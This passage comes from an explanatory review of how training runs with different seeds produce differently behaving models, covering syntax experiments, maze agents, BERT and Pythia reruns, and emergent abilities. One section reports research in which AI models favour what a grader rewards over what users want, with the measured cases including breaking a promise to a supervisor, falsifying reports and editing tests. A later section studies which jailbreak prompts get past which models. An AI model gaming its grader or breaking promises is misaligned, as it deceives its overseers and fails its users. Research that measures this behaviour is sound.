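The tense-inflection results were similar. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences whose subject and nearest noun differed in number. At 50%, most runs handled both right-branching and centre-embedded test sentences correctly. Phrases such as "the keys that unlock the cabinet", where both verbs share a subject, favoured the hierarchical rule more strongly than phrases such as "the keys that the bear uses", although the two types favoured it equally in question formation.

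Retraining alone would not have revealed all of this ambiguity. When nearly all the repeated statements were right-branching, the runs agreed, although a different set of statements could have produced the opposite rule with the same test score.

### Runs that never settle

Many runs on mixed data did not settle on either rule. Their training loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady, but their out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising and falling. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation:

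TV = (1/|T|) × Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Accₜ is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints, so TV is the average change from one checkpoint to the next. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or about 150 checkpoints. A run that jumped once from 0% to 100% and stayed there would have a TV of about 0.007, while one that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a TV of 0.6.

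Total variation (TV) was measured for training runs with 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded statements. In every mixture, the stable runs ended with accuracy near 0% or 100%, while runs with high TV tended to finish in between. The mixture affected how many runs became stable and which rule they followed.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are clearly bimodal only if the unstable runs are left out. Leaving them out would not by itself create two clusters, because a run that stayed at 50% throughout would have a TV of zero and count as stable. Qin and colleagues compare their clusters with those Juneja and colleagues found among fine-tuned BERT models.

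In an unstable run, the rule the finished model follows depends partly on when training stops. BERT's HANS scores also rose and fell during a single run, but the swings here could be much larger. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell steadily during training, yet some runs were still unstable at the end. A developer could not tell from the ordinary test score that a model saved a few thousand steps earlier might have formed questions differently.

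The variety of the training sentences also affected stability. Qin and colleagues counted the number of different syntax trees among the repeated statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so they count as one structure despite having no words in common. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the results fell into three ranges:

- **Fewer than 5 structures.** Training was stable, but the models did not learn a general rule. With a single structure, they applied the hierarchical rule to similar sentences and guessed on very different ones.
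- **From 5 to 20 structures.** Accuracy on the unambiguous questions became unstable.
- **At least 50 structures.** Runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with statements that were 99% right-branching, varying the structures in the remaining 1%. As the variety increased, the models again went from memorising, to instability, to learning a general rule. This time they learned the linear rule, so more varied data made them more consistent but no more likely to learn the right rule.

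### Structural grokking

In grokking, a network begins to do well on held-out data long after it has fitted its training data. In structural grokking, the network already does well on held-out data using a linear rule, and its out-of-distribution behaviour changes only after much more training, when it switches to a hierarchical rule.

As Qin and colleagues recount, researchers first concluded that transformers tend to learn linear rules. In 2023, Murty and colleagues argued that the earlier experiments had stopped too soon, and coined the term "structural grokking". If they are right, the length of training helps determine which rule a model learns, so two models with the same held-out accuracy can differ because one trained for longer.

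Qin and colleagues found the same delay with the original question-formation data, which contain a mixture of statements. By the time the training loss had levelled off, every run was following the linear rule and scored 0% on the unambiguous questions. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung up and down. The runs ended with very different scores, so more training did not reliably produce a lasting change of rule.

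The delay also depended on the data. Qin and colleagues report that models learned one rule straight away when the data contained no competing examples. They conclude that structural grokking results from competition between parts of the training data that favour different rules. This explains why only some datasets produce a delay, but it does not predict which rule a model trained from a given seed will learn.

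### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is a tendency to learn simpler functions first, or to prefer them when several functions fit the data. It could explain why the runs on the original data began with the linear rule, since finding the first auxiliary is easier than finding the main clause. Similarly, language models early in training behave much like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the previous few. The transformer trained on a's and b's also learned the simpler of its two rules first.

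The same architecture and optimizer led to the hierarchical rule when the statements were centre-embedded and to the linear rule when most of them were right-branching, so a fixed preference for the linear rule cannot explain which rule the finished models use. Researchers also disagree about which rule is simpler. In 2024, Ahuja and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis to argue that the hierarchical rule is the simpler account of English syntax, and that transformers favour it for this reason. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why models learn the supposedly simpler rule later, or why some runs never learn it.

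The two sides may disagree partly because they count different things when judging which rule is simpler. The linear rule is shorter if a model only has to form questions. But a model that also has to predict centre-embedded statements needs a way to connect a subject with a distant verb, and using the same method for questions adds little complexity. If so, the simplest solution depends on all the training data, including examples that contain no questions. This explanation fits the effect of the repeated statements, but Qin and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the solutions, so their experiments do not confirm it.

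Differences between seeds are harder to explain by simplicity bias, because a learner that always found the simplest solution would learn the same rule every time it trained on the same data. If two solutions are about equally simple, small random differences between runs might decide which one is learned, which would fit the larger number of unstable runs on mixed data. Simplicity bias would then help predict which datasets produce disagreement, but not which rule a particular run will learn.

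The models in these experiments had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to larger models or to models trained on many tasks. They also cite experiments in which transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on transcripts of conversations with children later learned the hierarchical rule for questions. A modern language model has been trained on many centre-embedded sentences, so it is unlikely to move the wrong auxiliary. Its training data may be less helpful in choosing between other pairs of rules.

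### Maze agents and colour channels

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for good results instead of showing it correct answers. A reward can be ambiguous in the same way as a training question. If an agent always gets its reward for reaching a yellow line, it could learn to look for lines, yellow things, or some feature its designers never considered.

Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze usually went to a yellow gem when the alternative was a red line, so they seemed to be choosing by colour rather than shape. In a follow-up experiment, researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes.

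They first trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the seed. They then offered the agents three different choices.

| Choice | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most went to the gem, and a few chose each about half the time |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many went to the line, while others still preferred the gem |
| Blue line or yellow gem | All preferred the gem, though some became worse at reaching a goal |

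In the green-line test, some agents with opposite preferences navigated equally well. They had all learned the task, but had learned to recognise the goal in different ways.

The explanation turned out to involve the format of the agents' images, which were three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow training line using either the red or the green grid. An agent that relied on the red grid would easily detect a yellow gem but barely detect a green line. A blue line would be nearly invisible in both grids, which fits the finding that every agent preferred the gem in that test.

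Background textures also affected the choice, because they were unevenly spread across the three colours. When the researchers trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared. But colour channels did not explain everything, since at least one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

A single test with a red line would have suggested that nearly all the agents relied on colour more than shape. The test with a green line showed that this was wrong, or at least incomplete. The seeds differed in a feature that people do not normally notice, and researchers found it only by changing the test objects and backgrounds.

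Some behaviours were also very rare. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested them in eleven settings. Only one agent preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. At that rate, a study with 50 seeds would have only about a 9% chance of including such an agent.

### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train language models on tasks such as programming. An automated grader scores the model's outputs, for example by running tests on a program and giving a reward if they pass. A model can earn this reward by trying to do what the user wants or by trying to satisfy the grader. Whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, both approaches lead to the same behaviour.

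Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell these approaches apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that give the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

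For example, one copy's documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents state the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses a list comprehension. The documents describe only what graders and users prefer, never how AI models behave, so the copies cannot simply imitate a model described in the text.

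The documents have to say that the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about one party at a time and found that the models often assumed the other parties would agree. A model that tries to please users might therefore adopt the grader's style because it expects users to like it too.

If R is the share of programs that use a feature f, the measure is

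Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, user opposes f) − logit R(user prefers f, grader opposes f)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model tends to side with the grader. The logit scale makes it easier to compare features that are already very common or very rare with features near 50%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download, and trained versions of it to please different known parties. The method correctly identified the versions that favoured the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It worked less well on the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that this version had learned its preference less firmly and that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

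They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints differed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents.

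In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set stated the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty |
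|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the gap came from the sharp fall in that rate when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

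The behaviour that the reward allows also seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where a model could earn rewards by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in list comprehension use in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

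The o3 experiment is about how training selects one rule over another. It does not compare seeds, because all four checkpoints came from a single run, which Højmark and colleagues list as a limitation. A model trained in a second run with the same settings might have become a reward-seeker sooner, later or not at all.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. This suggests that RL does not always make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it says little about chance differences between runs, because o3 and Olmo 3 had different data, sizes and training methods. The result may also reflect the difficulty of the measurement. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times,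 and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the setup did not work well.

### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Other researchers are trying to predict which behaviours RL will make more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use these measurements to test arguments about misaligned behaviour quantitatively. Like the o3 experiment, this work examines selection between rules rather than comparing seeds.

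A trait can spread even if the grader pays no attention to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each possible answer either has a trait or lacks it, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to be high together.

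Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and that 60% of the good answers but only 40% of the bad ones contain bullet points. Bullet points then appear in half of all answers. If training raises the share of good answers from 50% to 60%, the share with bullet points rises to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%, even though the grader ignored formatting. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same pattern in a small simulation, where traits became more common if they went with higher reward and rarer if they went with lower reward. A trait that appeared in none of the available answers could not spread.

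A behaviour's starting frequency therefore matters as well as its reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses both to predict how a model's behaviour will change during RL. It starts from the checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and uses a type of equation from population genetics. In the simplest such equation, the log-odds of a favoured behaviour rise by the same amount with every batch of training. A behaviour that begins in one answer in 10,000 then takes about twice as long to reach 50% of answers as one that begins in one in 100.

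Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. That is good for a method with a single constant fitted on one run, but it leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Chance could account for some of it, because a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers may not appear in the early batches, and training cannot reinforce it until it does. Repeating the same run with new seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

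The range of training tasks may also affect which rule a model learns. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only by that task, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all of them. In the toy model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This remains a hypothesis about real language models, but it resembles what Qin and colleagues found with sentences. Greater variety led their models to adopt a general rule, which was the wrong one when most of the statements were right-branching.

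## Differences between pretraining runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned all 100 of their BERT models from the same pretrained weights. Researchers can also repeat the pretraining to see how much a model's later behaviour depends on chance at that stage.

A pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training text. It can also change which documents appear together in a training sequence. The program that trained Pythia, a family of open language models, shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produces different sequences from the same documents.

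Few teams repeat pretraining, because it takes so much computation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, report that one run of BERT-base took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and current models are far larger. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a study of optimizers, calls it computationally impractical to repeat every setting with several seeds. It instead reports reruns of a few settings with the same seed, in which the losses differed by at most 0.0029. These reruns check that a result is repeatable, but not how much it would change with a new seed.

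*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter architecture of Meta's Llama 2, each on 210 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so each of these runs took about twelve times as much computation as one run of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

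Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times on books and Wikipedia, changing only the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on a range of tasks. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. The two models always had different fine-tuning seeds, so the difference between the columns shows the effect of also changing the pretraining seed.

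| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs on which the heuristics are wrong | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed raised the rate of disagreement by about 55% on both MNLI and HANS. The gap between the columns is nearly twice as large on HANS because models already disagreed more there. Accuracy on these HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

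Sellam and colleagues also measured gender correlation, or how closely a model's gender associations follow employment figures, with a pronoun task like the one D'Amour and colleagues used. They kept each BERT model's weights fixed and trained five small classifiers on top of it. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but gender correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range came from the classifiers. When Sellam and colleagues averaged the five classifiers for each BERT model, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. It would have been about 0.05 if pretraining had made no difference. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so training the classifiers explains only about a fifth of the variance in these averages. They then trained 25 new classifiers on each of five BERT models. One model stood out, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared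 with 0.37 for the model they chose as a baseline.

### Fifty Pythia runs

BERT learns by filling in missing words, while most current language models learn to predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied next-token models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, and the researchers saved 154 checkpoints from each run.

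The researchers found that pretraining was largely stable. With two exceptions, models of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, whichever seed they started from. Models of every size began to do better than random guessing at around step 1,000 of 143,000. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activations. The classifiers' scores rose and levelled off in much the same way for every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes.

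The models were less alike in their individual answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this would mean that two models chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Agreement had been higher around step 1,000, when κ was about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers by default at that point.

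Measures of gender bias also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. Sellam and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because the difference between their two BERT models was still statistically significant after they accounted for the small number of occupations in the test (p = 0.009). However, they had chosen the more unusual model after seeing its scores, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

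Both exceptions to the general stability were among the ten largest models. Their accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked. To study how they went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one.

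The weights of these runs began to look unusual long before their test scores fell. But the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, and by then a developer would have paid for most of the run. The outliers are weak evidence of underspecification because anyone watching the training loss would have seen the spikes, much as ordinary validation can detect the failed BERT-large runs in Jordan's study.

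The finding of broad stability is also limited because van der Wal and colleagues mostly used ordinary benchmarks rather than stress tests, which can reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. For example, ResNet-50 models looked almost identical until D'Amour and colleagues tested them on pixelated photographs.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Some abilities seem to be emergent, meaning they appear suddenly as models get larger. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. One explanation for the jumps is all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must get all 40 digits of an answer right, and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy on each digit from 90% to 99% raises its score from about 1% to 67%.

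Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose another explanation for emergent capabilities, based on differences between seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer numbers well, others doing badly, and few in between.

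To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged it over all problems. The results still formed two clusters.

Such clusters can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

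| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Very large | 80% | 77% | 95% |

The average rises steadily, but no single run scores near 41% or 59%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%, and might conclude that the ability requires a model of a certain size. The researcher would also have a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded. Using the same seed number for every size would not help, because the initial weights a seed produces for one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces for another.

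The addition results mostly followed this pattern. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs and their average score generally rose more gradually. Highly successful runs did appear abruptly, however, when the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. It took larger models for most runs to succeed.

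In a second task, counting, the average score fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs improved throughout, so the average fell because runs became less likely to succeed. A researcher with one run per size could easily have concluded that wider models were worse at counting.

### Restarting part of a larger model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the 500-million-parameter model, they repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

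| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 models on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. A model that scored near 0% was not answering in the required format, and most of the gap between the groups reflects whether a model had relearned that format. Models that scored clearly above 25% had also recovered some of their knowledge. With 10% MMLU data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 25% or more with every seed.

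The split also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But their losses on the training mixture as a whole formed one smooth cluster.

Replacing two layers only approximates a new pretraining run. All 80 models kept the same lower layers, so they shared most of what Qwen2.5 had already learned, and complete runs might differ more. But relearning a format after losing part of the network is an unusual task, and ordinary pretraining might not divide models so sharply. The experiment shows that different seeds can split versions of a real language model into two clusters, but not how common such clusters are among models trained from scratch.

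### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside the Pythia models when an ability appears. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and those before it, and these weights determine where the head takes information from. An attention pattern is sparse if most of the weight goes to a few tokens.

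In one test, the prompt was a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. For each run, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction. Some of the smaller models never reached this point. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters reached it in all ten runs, but at different times. Larger models learned the task earlier on average.

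The probability of the correct token stayed low for much of training and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, some heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both heads to complete the string.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They copied the attention pattern of one head at a time from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving the earlier checkpoint's weights unchanged. They then copied together the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the correct token most. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint already had much of what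 it needed to use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens. They found similar jumps in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

The copied patterns brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked much earlier in training. Each test also used a single prompt, and other prompts for the same task could have different jump times. The 16 most important heads overlapped only partly from one prompt to another, though the overlap was nearly five times what would be expected by chance.

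Experiments with artificial data suggest why the timing varies so much. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, so finding the right ones is a large part of the problem. The loss stayed level for long periods and fell suddenly each time the model learned another output bit. Models with different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

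Adding heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head learns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to have one that learns a useful pattern early. This would explain why larger Pythia models were faster and more reliable. It also means that some differences between seeds are temporary, so two runs that reach step 20,000 with different abilities may have the same ones by step 100,000. The researchers studied only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether more complex abilities develop in the same way.

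### Equal pretraining loss, different results later

Models with equal pretraining loss can differ after fine-tuning, as in the example of a small transformer embedded in a larger one. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied other cases using text generated from artificial grammars, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing words, including one with an extra training objective designed to make it worse at later tasks without raising its pretraining loss. They compared these models with a lookup table that represents each sentence by the exact probabilities of the missing word.

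The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results. Like Reizinger and colleagues' adversarial models, the second model shows that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. But Liu and colleagues also found differences between normally trained models. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

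They connect these differences with the flatness of the solution, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvature in every direction of weight space. A smaller trace means a flatter solution. On a third task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained with the harmful objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

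Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training continues to move towards flatter solutions after it reaches the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect model cannot predict every word, so each batch of text still shifts the weights at random, and these shifts add up to a slow drift towards flatter regions. Real models, however, have not reached that loss. Juneja and colleagues also found that sharpness, measured in the worst direction, predicted generalisation poorly among fine-tuned BERT models.

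*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models trained on real text. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and developers usually set its strength to 0.1. The researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay strengths and then fine-tuned them.

For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609. The models trained with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. A developer who chose by pretraining loss would have picked the worst of the three for those tasks. Lower loss still tended to go with better results overall, and Han and colleagues suggest that the benefits of lower loss may outweigh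 those of stronger weight decay in very large models or very long runs.

### A new seed or a new recipe

Changing the weight decay changes the training pipeline, so Han and colleagues' results show that pretraining loss can be a poor way to choose between pipelines. Their results don't show how much models from the same pipeline differ, but the 25 BERT models do. The distinction matters because developers can choose a better pipeline in advance, but they can find a better seed only by training several models and testing them.

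Researchers comparing pretraining recipes can also mistake a lucky seed for an improvement. Sellam and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias by continuing each BERT model's pretraining on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The models' gender correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so comparing one treated model with one untreated model would have shown little. They treated all 25 models and compared each with its own earlier version, and found that the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

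Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning. The average correlation was lower still, at 0.19, but this further improvement could have been due to chance. When they repeatedly drew random samples of both the seeds and the test examples and recalculated the difference, p was 0.13. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, which would have suggested a clear improvement, but it ignores the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test examples.

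The effect of a training recipe can be consistent across seeds on one test and not on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* studies 3-billion-parameter models trained first on an artificial language of brackets and then on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the bracket training's effect kept the same direction on every category of ordinary task, but on BLiMP, a grammar test, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studies this kind of training in several languages and reports unexpectedly large differences between three runs of the same setup.

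Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay helped in two model families, at several sizes and on twelve fine-tuning tasks, so their main result is less likely to come from lucky random seeds. A small gap between any two of their models could still be due to chance.

### Whether scale removes the differences

Several results suggest that larger models vary less between runs. All ten Pythia runs learned to complete the repeated string at the two largest sizes, and the larger Qwen2.5 model relearned the MMLU format with every seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. This later convergence was faster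 in larger models and did not occur in the smallest.

Like held-out loss, this measure gives almost no weight to rare prompts. The models also converged less reliably on rare tokens than on common ones, and less reliably on content words than on function words such as "the" and "of". Two large models could therefore agree closely on ordinary text and still respond differently to an unusual request.

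Variation remains at larger sizes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds, on 100 billion tokens each. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the models read the data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Perplexity, a measure of loss, and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, were relatively stable. Some of the variation on the other benchmarks may be noise. By Jordan's formula, scores on a two-option test with 1,000 questions and a 40% error rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points even if the models were equally accurate.

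Larger models can also differ more sharply between runs. Zhao and colleagues repeated Qin and colleagues' question-formation experiment with 80 seeds, using data in which 90% of the sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. Models with three layers formed a single cluster at about 70% accuracy on the unambiguous questions, because few of them applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models had enough capacity to follow a rule consistently, but the training questions did not determine which one they learned.

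More capacity can therefore help when a model is too small to learn the right answer, as with the repeated strings, but it does not necessarily determine which solution the model learns when several fit the data. Refusals of harmful requests can also differ between pretraining runs.

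## Differences in refusals and misaligned behaviour

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly during post-training, the stage after pretraining. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models that had no safety training, so their comparison could not show whether a new pretraining run changes which requests a model refuses.

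### 150 models with the same safety training

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with DataDecide, a collection of open models from the research institute Ai2. DataDecide covers 25 data recipes, which differ in the source of the pretraining text and in how Ai2 filtered and mixed it. For each recipe, Ai2 pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

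They then tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past safety training. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and an automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. Two models' rates are highly correlated if the same prompts tend to get past both.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
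|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The three kinds of pair came out in this order for all 25 recipes. Changing the pretraining run accounted for 0.173 of the 0.205 fall, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The pattern also appeared outside jailbreaks. With the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, the correlation on plain harmful requests was 0.990 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.890 for models from different runs. On harmless prompts it was 0.988 and 0.851.

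A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts on which one model failed most often and measured how often other models failed on them. Models from a different run of the same data failed about 93% as often, so a prompt that one model fails to refuse is likely to work to some extent on the others. But the remaining differences were distinctive enough that the researchers could match every model to the other model from its pretraining run, out of 75 candidates, using only its non-refusal rates. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, the match was correct 98% of the time.

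The order of the post-training examples had very little effect on which prompts a model failed to refuse. This differs from the BERT experiments, where fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights disagreed widely on some kinds of sentence. One possible reason is that each BERT run started with a new, randomly initialised classifier layer, while Chang and colleagues added no new weights.

### Correcting for noise

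Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a non-refusal rate. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Two identical models would therefore get different lists, and their correlation would be below 1. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

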